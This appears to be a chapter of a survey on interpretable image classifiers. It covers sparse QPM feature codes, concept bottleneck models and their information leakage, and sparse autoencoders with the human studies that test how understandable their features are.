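The Bronzed Cowbird and the Shiny Cowbird are both dark birds, and people can tell them apart by the Bronzed Cowbird's red eye. In one QPM model, the two species share four features. Since each has five, each also has one of its own, and the Bronzed Cowbird's own feature appears to respond to the red eye. With invented values, the calculation looks like this:

| | Eye visible | Eye hidden |
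|---|---|---|
| Four shared features, added up | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Bronzed Cowbird's own feature ("red eye") | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Shiny Cowbird's own feature | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Bronzed Cowbird score** | **7.9** | **6.6** |
| **Shiny Cowbird score** | **6.8** | **6.8** |

The shared features separate the cowbirds from most other species but cancel out when the model compares the two cowbirds with each other. As long as the Shiny Cowbird's own feature stays low, the choice between them depends only on the red-eye feature. Neither a heatmap nor a list of 2,048 weights explains so briefly why the model chose one species over another.

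The codes also let a reader predict mistakes. Norrenbrock and colleagues show that their model can mistake a Bronzed Cowbird for a Shiny Cowbird when the eye isn't visible. Another QPM model separates Rottweilers from Dobermans by their heads alone, and it can confuse them when something covers the head. These are selected examples and don't show how often such predictions are correct.

When the deciding feature is unclear, *CHiQPM* can return a group of species instead of a single one. It ranks the predicted species' features by how active they are in the photograph and returns every species with the same features at the top of its ranking. Matching the top three features gave groups that averaged 2.1 species and contained the right one 91.6% of the time. A standard method that uses only the scores achieves similar reliability with smaller groups, but the species in them look less alike.

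### Two million possible codes

None of these accuracies shows that the features mean anything. The number of ways to choose five features out of 50 is

50! / (5! × 45!) = 2,118,760

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so it needs fewer than one in 2,000 of the available combinations of five features. Even 13 features would allow 1,287 combinations, enough to give every class its own. Each class can therefore have a unique combination even if the features mean nothing to a person, just as a warehouse can give every product a different five-digit number that tells customers nothing about it.

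Retraining the network with its final layer frozen can produce features with no single meaning, because the network improves its score by turning on the right five features for each class, whatever those features respond to. A feature shared by 100 unrelated classes could learn to detect some by texture, some by background and some by shape. The model would still be sparse and its five-term sums easy to check, but knowing that a class uses features 7, 12, 23, 31 and 48 would not help someone predict how the model will classify a new photograph.

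Two facts suggest that the codes are not arbitrary. First, the solver assigns each class features that already correlate with it, so the codes start from patterns the network had learned. Second, accuracy in *Take 5* drops steeply once the number of features falls below a level that depends on the dataset, so the networks can't learn every mathematically possible code. A direct test would be to assign the codes at random and retrain. If accuracy hardly changed, high accuracy would be no evidence that the features are meaningful.

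### Do the features match what people see?

The bird collection is the best place to check what the features mean, because people have labelled its pictures for 312 attributes, such as wing colour and bill shape. Norrenbrock and colleagues compared each feature's average value on pictures with and without an attribute. In their example model, some features matched colours, one matched needle-shaped bills, and others matched no attribute. The bill feature had a non-zero weight for all four species that commonly have such a bill.

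They also studied a model of aircraft types, where there were no attributes to compare the features with. One feature seemed to respond to aircraft with four engines. For two such types, the feature was weakest in photographs that didn't show all four engines clearly. This is a sensible way to test a label, although they say the feature might respond to propellers instead.

*CHiQPM* reports an overall score called Feature Alignment. For each feature, it finds the attribute whose presence raises the feature's value the most, and divides that increase by the feature's average value. CHiQPM scores 3.8 and QPM 1.9, so CHiQPM's features appear to match human attributes twice as well.

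Part of that increase probably comes from how the score is calculated. A feature that equals 1 when an attribute is present and 0 otherwise matches that attribute perfectly. If the attribute appears in half the pictures, the feature's average is 0.5 and its score is 2, but if the attribute appears in a tenth of them, the score is 10. Features that are active less often can therefore score higher without matching anything better, and CHiQPM's new loss reduces the share of non-zero feature values from 40% to 22%. A plain penalty on feature values, which contains no information about classes or attributes, also raised the score from 3.0 to 3.4, compared with 3.8 for the new loss.

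Another measure, Structural Grounding, compares the codes instead of the individual features. It measures how similar the codes are for the 25 pairs of species that are most alike according to the human attributes. Two random codes would share half a feature on average, which gives a score of about 10%. QPM scores 47.9%, so these species share more than two of their five features. CHiQPM scores 75.0%, close to the highest score possible when no two codes can be identical. This high score is partly built in, because CHiQPM forces similar species to share features, but the solver doesn't use the human attributes. The birds' codes clearly reflect which species look alike, so they aren't arbitrary, but this doesn't show that a person could say what any one feature responds to.

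When Norrenbrock and colleagues compared only the two cowbirds, the red-eye feature's value was higher on pictures marked "red eye" by almost four times its average. Nearly any feature that separates the two species would pass this test, because only one of them has red eyes, so the photographs with hidden eyes are better evidence. Across all 200 species, the feature lost most of its connection with red eyes, because it also responds to other things in other birds. The researchers describe QPM's features as polysemantic overall but perhaps with a single meaning among similar classes. If so, a reader could rely on the label "red eye" when comparing cowbirds, but not when searching the whole model for classes that depend on eye colour.

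The evidence for ImageNet is much weaker. ImageNet has no comparable attributes, so Norrenbrock and colleagues used a language model to rate how similar the class names are. The model rated "hog" and "tank" as more alike than "Rottweiler" and "Doberman", so QPM's score of 34.5% on this version of Structural Grounding means little. Each feature is also used for about 100 classes, which makes it easier for a feature to have unrelated meanings. *CHiQPM* reports that some features' maps don't seem to highlight what the feature responds to, and that much of one feature's activity falls on the same patch in many images.

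Some features may respond to a consistent pattern that people have never named. *CHiQPM* suggests teaching people such features as new words, which could work for a pattern like the ridges shared by corduroy and ploughed fields. Telling these features apart from ones that mix several meanings would require a study with people, which *CHiQPM* leaves to future work.

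## Predicting named concepts before the class

Norrenbrock and colleagues trained networks that use few features and then had to work out what those features meant. In a concept bottleneck model, the designers choose the concepts first, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak", and the model must predict these concepts before it predicts the class. If this works, people don't have to guess what each feature means.

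### How a concept bottleneck works

Lampert and colleagues recognised animals in roughly this way in 2009, but ordinary deep networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, returned to the idea and built the concepts into a deep network. The model has two steps:

c = g(x), y = f(c)

The model predicts the class y as f(g(x)), where x is the picture, g is a network that outputs one number per concept, and f uses only those numbers. To build g, one layer of an ordinary network is given exactly one unit per concept, and each unit is trained to match its concept's labels.

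They tried three ways of training the two steps:

1. In independent training, g learns to predict the labelled concepts, and f learns to predict the class from the correct labels. The two meet only when the model is used.
2. In sequential training, g learns in the same way, but f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included.
3. In joint training, both learn together by minimising (class error) + λ · (sum of the concept errors), where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

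One model used a single linear layer to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes. Another graded arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

| Model | Species correct | Bird attributes correct | Typical error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% | 0.418 |
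| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 90.7% | 0.441 |

An ordinary network predicts no concepts, so for the last row the researchers fitted linear detectors to its internal features. Those detectors made almost three times as many mistakes as the bottlenecks, which suggests that people who know which concepts they want should train the network to predict them. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knees, but on birds it reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than six with the other two training methods.

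The original annotations of the bird photographs were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If most crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow got that label, even one whose wings were hidden. A network can therefore get the wing label right by recognising a crow from its head, so 97% accuracy on attributes doesn't show that the network detects each attribute in the image.

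### Correcting a concept

A person who disagrees with the model about one concept can correct that concept's value. Suppose "red eye" has a weight of 3 for the Bronzed Cowbird and zero for the Shiny Cowbird, and all the other attributes add up to 2.0 for the Bronzed and 2.6 for the Shiny. In a dark photograph, the model gives "red eye" a value of only 0.1, so the Bronzed Cowbird scores 2.3 and the model predicts Shiny Cowbird. A birdwatcher who can see that the eye is red changes the value to 1, which raises the Bronzed Cowbird's score to 5.0 and makes it the model's prediction.

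Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird model needed corrections to several groups of attributes, such as all the wing colours, before its accuracy rose much. Real experts would make some mistakes, so these gains are optimistic.

Corrections helped most with independent training, where f had learned from true concept labels. In a jointly trained knee model with a low λ, substituting the true concepts made the predictions slightly worse. Replacing the knee model's f with a linear layer, which is easier to read, made corrections less effective, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

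### Additive models on parts and attributes

Once a picture is represented as a list of named concepts, f can be an additive model like the one for pneumonia. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, took this approach with 278 bird features such as "orange legs" and "needle-shaped beak". They trained a linear detector for each feature, applied it at every position on a 14 by 14 grid over the photograph, and kept the highest value.

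Learning a separate function for each of hundreds or thousands of features is slow, so their model builds every graph out of the same 100 curves:

f_i(x_i) = a_i1 · h_1(x_i) + a_i2 · h_2(x_i) + ... + a_i100 · h_100(x_i)

All features share the curves h and differ only in the amounts a. Each feature still has one graph, so a reader never has to look at the shared curves. The largest test used 2,618 combinations of parts and attributes to recognise 114 kinds of everyday object.

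| Model on top of the concepts | 200 bird species | 1,486 bird species | Everyday objects (detection score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 74.5% | 39.3% | 19.2 |
| Additive | 76.8% | 42.3% | 21.7 |
| Additive, with pairs of features | 77.7% | 46.8% | 23.8 |
| Unrestricted neural network | 76.8% | 45.8% | 23.8 |

So once the concepts are given, using a model that people can graph loses little or no accuracy. But the unrestricted network in the last row was also given the concepts instead of the pixels, so the table doesn't show how much was lost in going from the picture to the concepts.

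The number of features is again a problem. The additive model for 200 species has 278 graphs and, because each species weights each graph differently, 55,600 weights. Another version adds functions for 38,503 pairs of features, which improves accuracy by less than one percentage point on the smaller bird collection and about 4.5 points on the larger one.

### Concepts from language models

Few image collections have labels for 112 attributes, so later bottleneck models get their concepts from other sources. Most leave a trained network unchanged and fit concept detectors to its features. The labels may come from a separate collection such as Broden, which covers about 1,200 objects, parts, materials and colours. They may also come from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which turns pictures and text into lists of numbers and gives matching pictures and captions similar lists. A program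 can then score a photograph for "hooked beak" by measuring how similar the photograph's list is to the list for those words. Other bottleneck models first find features with sparse autoencoders and then name them.

A language model can also write the vocabulary. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a model for ImageNet that uses 4,523 concepts obtained from GPT-3. When the researchers generated the vocabulary again, they got 4,380 concepts, and accuracy barely changed, from 71.95% to 71.89%. The explanations of individual pictures changed much more. In one example, both versions relied on "wipes" and "toiletries", but by different amounts. A reader can't tell from the accuracy which explanation to believe.

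### Concept scores that contain more than their names

A bottleneck is supposed to pass on only the concepts. In most versions, though, a concept is a number rather than a yes or no. Values of 0.93 and 0.98 both mean that the bird has black wings, but a jointly trained network can output 0.93 for one species and 0.98 for another, and f can learn to tell the species apart by the difference. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

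In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage by training knee models with only one concept each and comparing them with a classifier that received the true value of the same concept. A single clinical finding shouldn't be enough to grade a knee well, and a model that uses only that finding shouldn't do much better than the classifier.

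| Model | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten, so a number labelled "bone spurs" evidently carried the information meant to be spread across all ten. The other two models stayed close to the true values, as they should.

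Margeloiu and colleagues also made heatmaps for single concepts in the bird models. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the legs, even with independent training. The researchers acknowledge that heatmaps are weak evidence, but these results are what one would expect from labels assigned by species.

Training a unit to predict a concept ensures that its output contains information about the concept, but the output can also contain other information. In the information-theory terms used in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), ordinary concept training rewards a representation for being sufficient (keeping everything about the concept) but not for being minimal (keeping only that).

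To measure leakage, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare what a score reveals about the class with what the true label reveals:

leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(score i; class) − I(label i; class)] / H(class))

H(class) is the uncertainty about the class before seeing the image, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the label "black wings" removes 20% of the uncertainty about the species and the model's score for "black wings" removes 35%, the leakage is 0.15. A similar formula measures how much information one concept's score gives about the other concepts.

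Two of their models for pictures of simple 3D shapes show why the usual accuracy figures are not enough. Both models predicted every concept and every class correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model still classified every picture correctly, but the other's class accuracy fell to about 33%. The second model's class predictor, f, depended on small differences between the predicted concept scores, which the corrections erased.

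Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local tissue sample, such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, and the model could learn to store information about spread in its score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread as well, which would be dangerous for the patient.

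Removing concepts that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Leakage also rose when f was too simple for the task, which is a problem because a simple f makes the model readable. Some newer models are designed to allow leakage. Concept embedding models represent each concept as a list of numbers instead of one, which improves accuracy. On birds, their accuracy stays about the same after up to 90% of the concepts are removed, so their predictions probably don't depend much on the concepts that are supposed to explain them.

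*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the formula to four designs, training each one once. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098 and a probabilistic version 0.108. The fourth, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but that was because it predicts the class from the picture and not from its concepts. These quantities are difficult to estimate. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested a related measure on artificial data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate it.

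### Random words as concepts

A concept bottleneck's accuracy need not come from the meaning of its concepts. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the vocabulary of a CLIP-based bottleneck with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law such as "jurisprudentes". Both versions classified over 85% of pictures correctly on a 100-class portion of ImageNet.

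The explanation takes only a little algebra. Suppose a network has two features, a1 and a2, and two concept scores that are arbitrary mixtures of them:

s1 = a1 + a2, s2 = a1 − a2

A class score of 2·s1 + s2 then equals 3·a1 + a2, and training can produce any other weighted sum of a1 and a2 by choosing different weights for s1 and s2, so the bottleneck changes only the labels in the explanation. CLIP turns even a random string into a list of numbers, and a picture's similarity to that list is another mixture of the picture's features. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem, and it affects several influential designs, including the label-free one.

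This works only if there are enough concepts. Fifty mixtures can't in general reproduce 2,048 separate features, whereas 4,523 easily can. But fewer than 2,048 may be enough. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a network's features tend to vary together. If they vary in only m independent directions, m random mixtures are enough to recover them all. Squashing each score into a fixed range doesn't prevent this in principle, because a classifier can undo it.

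Accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concept names are correct. The same was true of QPM's five-feature codes. The names may still be correct, since a detector for "red crest" may work well in a model that would have been just as accurate with "jurisprudentes" in its place. Checking this requires comparing the concept scores with labelled pictures, which is the work that label-free models were designed to avoid.

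*Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) describes an earlier study in which a bottleneck classifier performed better with CLIP's concept scores than with the correct concepts, which suggests that the classifier was using scores for irrelevant concepts.

Tapli and colleagues address this by putting a small non-linear network between the picture's features and the concept scores, so that the two steps no longer collapse into one. Nonsense words then give lower accuracy than relevant ones, which makes accuracy a more useful test of a whole vocabulary, though still not of any single concept in it.

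### Concepts that are harder to learn than classes

People expect a model to recognise a bathroom by first recognising a toilet or a shower. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether the concepts used to explain a model's predictions are easier to recognise than the classes it predicts. They used the features of a network trained on ImageNet to fit a linear detector for each concept in the Broden dataset, then compared the detectors with a network's scores for 365 kinds of scene.

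They measured this by average precision, which is high when a detector ranks pictures that contain a concept or class above pictures that don't. Average precision is lower for rare ones, so they adjusted all the results as if every concept and class were equally common. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For birds, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

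The score for bathrooms was 43.3%, higher than for any of the five concepts with the most weight in the explanation of "bathroom": toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). A network that is better at recognizing bathrooms than any of these concepts probably isn't using them to recognize bathrooms in the way the explanation suggests.

This argument is strong but not conclusive. Several poor detectors can together make a good classifier if their mistakes differ. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the scene network was trained on scenes while the concept detectors used features learned for another task, although using features from a network trained on scenes made no significant difference. Koh and colleagues' bird detectors were far better than 2.3% suggests, but their whole network was trained on the attributes, with labels cleaned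 up by species, and they used a different measure. A network may be able to learn concepts when trained on them, even if those concepts poorly describe a network trained without them.

### One network, two sets of names

Ramaswamy and colleagues also explained one scene network twice, using two parts of Broden: ADE20k, with 19,733 pictures, and Pascal, with 10,103. They used Network Dissection, which names a unit after the labelled concept that best matches the places where the unit is active. Of 123 units, 60 received very different names depending on which part was used. Unit 239, for example, was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

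Explanations of whole classes also changed with the dataset. The main concepts for an ice-hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Dogs mattered for cornfields in only one of the two explanations, perhaps because 12% of the Pascal pictures contain a dog, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k.

A further test compared the two collections using directions in the network's feature space that separate pictures with a concept from pictures without it. For 32 concepts that both collections label, the average similarity between the direction from one collection and the direction from the other was only about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet most of the directions detected their concept well within their own collection. Apparently each direction reflected whatever accompanied the concept in that collection, much as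 Farhadi and colleagues' "wheel" detector had learned to detect metal.

The network itself does not change, so at least one explanation in each conflicting pair must be misleading about it. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled pictures that resemble the network's training data, but few large image collections have concept labels.

Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the danger in advance. Leaving out terms that they argue are constant or small, a concept detector's error on new pictures is at most

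error on the labelled pictures + ½ · (difference between the two collections)

To estimate the difference between the image collections, researchers train a separate classifier to tell them apart. If it can do so easily, there is little reason to trust the concept detectors. Labels from a vision-language model avoid the mismatch because the model can label the same pictures the image classifier uses, but these labels contain mistakes. Random mistakes tend to cancel out in training, while consistent ones, such as always marking "sky" and "clouds" together, teach the detector the wrong concept.

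### Yes-or-no answers and shorter lists

The simplest defense against leakage is to round every concept to yes or no, so that 0.93 and 0.98 both become yes. Rounding alone doesn't guarantee that leakage stops, because a network could still use wrong answers as a code for the species, and 112 yes-or-no answers hold far more than the eight bits needed to identify one of 200 species. Independent training prevents this, because f is trained only on true concept labels and so can't learn the code. Parisini and colleagues found leakage close to zero in models that combined rounding with independent training.

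The loss of accuracy depends on how complete the concepts are. With all 112 attributes, Koh and colleagues' independently trained model was about four percentage points less accurate than their jointly trained one. When Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) kept only 22 of the attributes in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds.

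Another option is to allow fewer concepts, which makes it harder to rebuild the network's features from the scores. It also helps readers. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, people missed more concepts as the checklist grew from 8 to 32. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), average accuracy on three picture collections was reasonable with 50 concepts and had almost stopped rising at 300. Researchers should still test the same number of random concepts, because 50 arbitrary mixtures might do equally well.

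Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, put these choices into a single method for explaining an existing network. The user sets the number of concepts, decides whether they are yes-or-no labels, probabilities or unrestricted numbers, and decides whether the explanation should match all of the network's class scores or only its top choice. The method then looks for concepts and weights that minimise

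λ1 · (mismatch with the network's output) + λ2 · (mismatch with the labelled concepts)

The table shows how far the explanation's scores were from the network's when the aim was to match all of the network's scores. Lower is better, and figures are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Concepts allowed | True yes-or-no labels | Unrestricted numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 16 | 4.20 | 0.93 |
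| 16 groups of scenes | 32 | 2.95 | 1.26 |
| Individual scenes | 32 | 4.12 | 2.20 |

The version that is easiest for people to follow was about two to four and a half times as far from the network. Some of the advantage of unrestricted numbers is probably leakage. The researchers note that such a score can include other information, even concepts that nobody labelled. The numbers would then match the network better partly because their names describe them less well.

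The settings also changed which concepts appeared. With yes-or-no labels, the top three concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building (which counted against it) and pillow when the explanation had to match all the scores. When it had to match only the top choice, they were cap, buffet and saucepan. For individual scenes, two versions typically shared only one of their ten most important concepts. The versions used the same network and labelled pictures, and differed only in the definition of a good explanation.

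### Leaving part of the decision unnamed

If named concepts can't account for everything, a model can keep the rest in a separate, unnamed part. ELUDE, an earlier method from the group behind UFO, does this for existing networks. It first explains as much of the network's predictions as it can with a few true yes-or-no concepts per class, then uses unlabeled features to describe the rest. Readers still can't interpret that remainder, but they can see how large it is, whereas with leakage the same information is hidden under a familiar word.

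Espinosa Zarlenga goes further and defends letting such information into the bottleneck itself. The paper's main example adds 500 unnamed units to the 22 bird attributes. This raised accuracy from 47.6% to 73.3%, while the average AUC of the concept predictions fell only from 93.9% to 93.7%.

Koh and colleagues had warned that an unnamed channel makes corrections unreliable, because f may also get information about a concept from that channel. To address this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss that penalises class errors made after the true concepts replace the predicted ones. With a strong enough penalty, the model with 500 unnamed units responded well to corrections. Applying the loss to 22 units of an ordinary network with no concept training made even that network correctable, and those units came to match the attributes moderately well, with an average AUC of 81%.

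To check whether the model still used the attributes, Espinosa Zarlenga compared its five largest weights for each species with those of the independently trained model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 that two independently trained models share. Without the extra loss, the overlap was only 2.0. The paper concludes that if people call one of these models interpretable, they have little reason not to call the other interpretable too.

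However, the five largest weights may leave out much of the decision, as the ten largest did in ResNet-50's original final layer. The 500 unnamed units could together matter a great deal even if each has a small weight. The accuracy figures suggest that they do, since the model identifies about 26 more birds per hundred than the 22 attributes alone allow.

Parisini and colleagues think a task isn't suited to a concept-based model if the available concepts can't predict the class well and nobody can supply more. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and that a model without the unnamed part would explain no more and make many more mistakes. That is a good argument for someone who wants help identifying birds, but a weaker one for someone checking the model for an asthma rule, because the rule could be in the unnamed part.

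## Splitting mixed network units into sparse features

Concept bottlenecks use names that people chose in advance, but other researchers search what an existing network has learned for features that each have a single meaning, and name them afterwards. The network's own units are hard to interpret directly because there are thousands of them, and many respond to several unrelated things.

### What single units respond to

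InceptionV1, a well-studied image classifier, has over 5,000 channels in nine convolutional layers, according to *Learned Features*, a chapter of an online textbook. To find out what a channel responds to, a researcher can search a collection for the photographs that activate it most. If they all show a dog with a tennis ball, it isn't clear whether the channel responds to the dog or the ball, so researchers also generate pictures, starting from random noise and changing the pixels until the channel activates strongly. Two generated pictures and eight photographs per channel would make more than 50,000 images.

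Some channels have one clear meaning, while others are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (2020) describes one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The pictures generated for this unit contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it doesn't seem to detect a subtle property shared by cats and cars. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reports another InceptionV1 unit that responds to dog noses and metal poles. Mixed units also make the weights hard to read. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

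Network Dissection, the method that named the same unit "pool table" and "horse", also gives a rough count of the units that match no concept. It marks the places where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with outlines of labelled concepts. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover, and a unit counts as a detector if it scores above 0.04. If the marked places covered 1,000 pixels and the outlines of dogs covered 1,500, an overlap of 100 pixels would be enough, since 100 / 2,400 is about 0.042. Even with this low threshold, 193 of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG, another classifier, matched no concept, and 91 matched "dog".

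Single units are still easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. In the Network Dissection experiments, fewer of the mixtures matched a concept than the original units did, although the network could classify pictures just as well with either. But a well-chosen mixture may be easier to interpret than a single unit. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) examines a unit that responds to apples, sports and net-like patterns, and finds two mixtures of units that separate these kinds of picture. Researchers call such a mixture a direction, because its weights, one for each unit, define a direction in the space of all possible activations.

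### Three features in two units

*Zoom In* suggests why networks mix meanings. InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars and responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such unit, and the information about cars is spread over several units that mainly detect dogs. The article calls this superposition and proposes that it lets a network store more features than it has units. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can usually distinguish which one activated a unit.

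A small example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose two units have to store three features:

| What the picture contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A beak | 1 | 0 |
| A wheel | 0 | 1 |
| Snow | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Both units are now polysemantic, since the first responds to beaks and snow and the second to wheels and snow. If a picture produces activations of 0.6 and 0.8, it could contain snow at full strength, or a beak at strength 0.6 and a wheel at strength 0.8. We can't tell which from the activations alone. If pictures usually contain few features, snow is the better guess because it needs only one, but the guess will be wrong when the picture actually contains a beak and a wheel.

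The superposition hypothesis extends this to whole networks. It states that a list of activations e is a sum of a few features taken from a much longer list:

e = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + ... + zm·dm

Each d is a feature's direction, each z is that feature's strength, and nearly all the z values are zero for any one picture. The number of features, m, is larger than the number of units. Three directions in two dimensions overlap a lot, but a real layer has hundreds of dimensions. A layer can have only as many directions exactly at right angles to each other as it has units, but *Zoom In* points out that exponentially many can be almost at right angles, so each feature interferes only slightly with most others.

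The equation does not require the directions to mean anything to people. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that researchers often assume that they do, checking only that the list is long, the features are sparse and the directions barely overlap.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the features from the activations. Leaving out some constants, it has two steps:

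z = s(We + b), ê = Dz

The first step multiplies the activations e by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a function s that sets most of the results to zero. In a common version, s keeps only the K largest values. The second step multiplies the resulting strengths z by D, whose columns are the directions, to produce ê, a reconstruction of e. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimize the squared difference between e and ê. It uses no labels and leaves the original network unchanged.

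Older versions penalise the sum of the strengths instead of fixing K. In the example above, "snow" and "beak and wheel" both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but "snow" has a total strength of 1 and "beak and wheel" has 1.4, so "snow" gets the smaller penalty.

Once the autoencoder is trained, its features can take the place of units in a classifier's last step. If a linear layer gives the activations weights w for some class, then

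score ≈ (w·d1)·z1 + (w·d2)·z2 + ... + (w·dm)·zm

apart from a constant. The score is again a sum over features, with one weight per feature and class, and most terms are zero. It is only approximately right, because the reconstruction leaves something out.

For their 2026 study of six vision transformers, Colin and colleagues trained one autoencoder per model on ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs. Most of the models compute 768 numbers for each of 196 patches in a photograph, so their autoencoders each learned from about 250 million patches. Working on patches also lets people see where in a photograph a feature responds.

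### Ten times as many features

Colin and colleagues gave each autoencoder ten times as many features as the model has activations per patch and allowed 38 of them to be active at once.

| | Original activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 768 | 7,680 |
| Used for one patch | 768 | 38 |
| Values for one photograph | 150,528 | up to 7,448 |

One photograph happens to have exactly as many original activations as pixel values. The autoencoder reduces the activations by a factor of 20, to at most 7,448 values, but the list of features a reader may have to learn is ten times as long as the list of original units. Reading 7,680 feature names at ten seconds each would take 21 hours, and someone would have to write them first. The 7,448 values aren't all different features, since one feature can be active on many patches. DINOv2 uses smaller patches, 256 per photograph, so its limit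 is 9,728 values.

Showing people only the most important features doesn't shorten the list much. Colin and colleagues picked the three features that contributed most to the prediction for each of 559 varied photographs, after excluding those active on more than a tenth of all patches. To follow these three features in every photograph, a person would have to learn 1,305 different features for the supervised model ViT-B and 545 for CLIP. If the photographs had shared no features, the total would have been 1,677.

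A narrower collection of images may need fewer features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) used 909,873 slices from CT and MRI scans. With the best ten features from one medical network, an anatomy classifier had an AUC of about 0.80, which is 87.8% of the 0.907 it had with all 1,536 original numbers. This percentage understates the loss, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The ten features kept roughly 73% of the improvement over guessing.

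### A flaw in earlier tests of meaning

The longer list is useful only if people understand its features better. In 2021, Borowski and colleagues introduced a popular test of how well people understand a unit. Participants see photographs that activate the unit strongly and others that activate it very little, then choose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) quotes their finding that generated pictures are much less informative than natural photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues later applied the test to 80 units in each of nine models and concluded that more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret.

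Participants can pass this test by elimination. If the photographs with low activation all show corn, and one of the two new photographs does too, the other must be the answer, whatever the unit responds to. To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the photographs with high activation with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Without elimination, participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

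Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and the transformer about 26, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the order reverses. However, ResNet-50 also had less room to improve because its baseline was higher. As a share of the largest possible improvement, the two gains are almost equal, at 57.5% and 56.9%. The control shows that the old test can't rank these two models, but it doesn't show that the transformer is easier to understand.

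### Pointing at features and describing them

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that can't be solved by elimination. In both, participants saw nine photographs that activate a feature strongly, a heatmap for each showing where the feature responds, and a generated picture. In the pointing task, they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. In the describing task, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

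The pointing score depends on how the clicked pixel ranks in the new photograph's heatmap. A pixel with the map's average value scores 50, and the highest pixel scores 100. If 60% of the pixels are below the average and the clicked pixel is higher than 90% of all pixels, it ranks 30 percentage points above the average, out of a possible 40. It therefore scores 50 + 50 × 30/40 = 87.5.

Descriptions are scored on plausibility and agreement. The plausibility score uses CLIP to measure how well a description fits small crops around the places where the feature responds most. Descriptions written for other features score 0.19 on average. The agreement score uses a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

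| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
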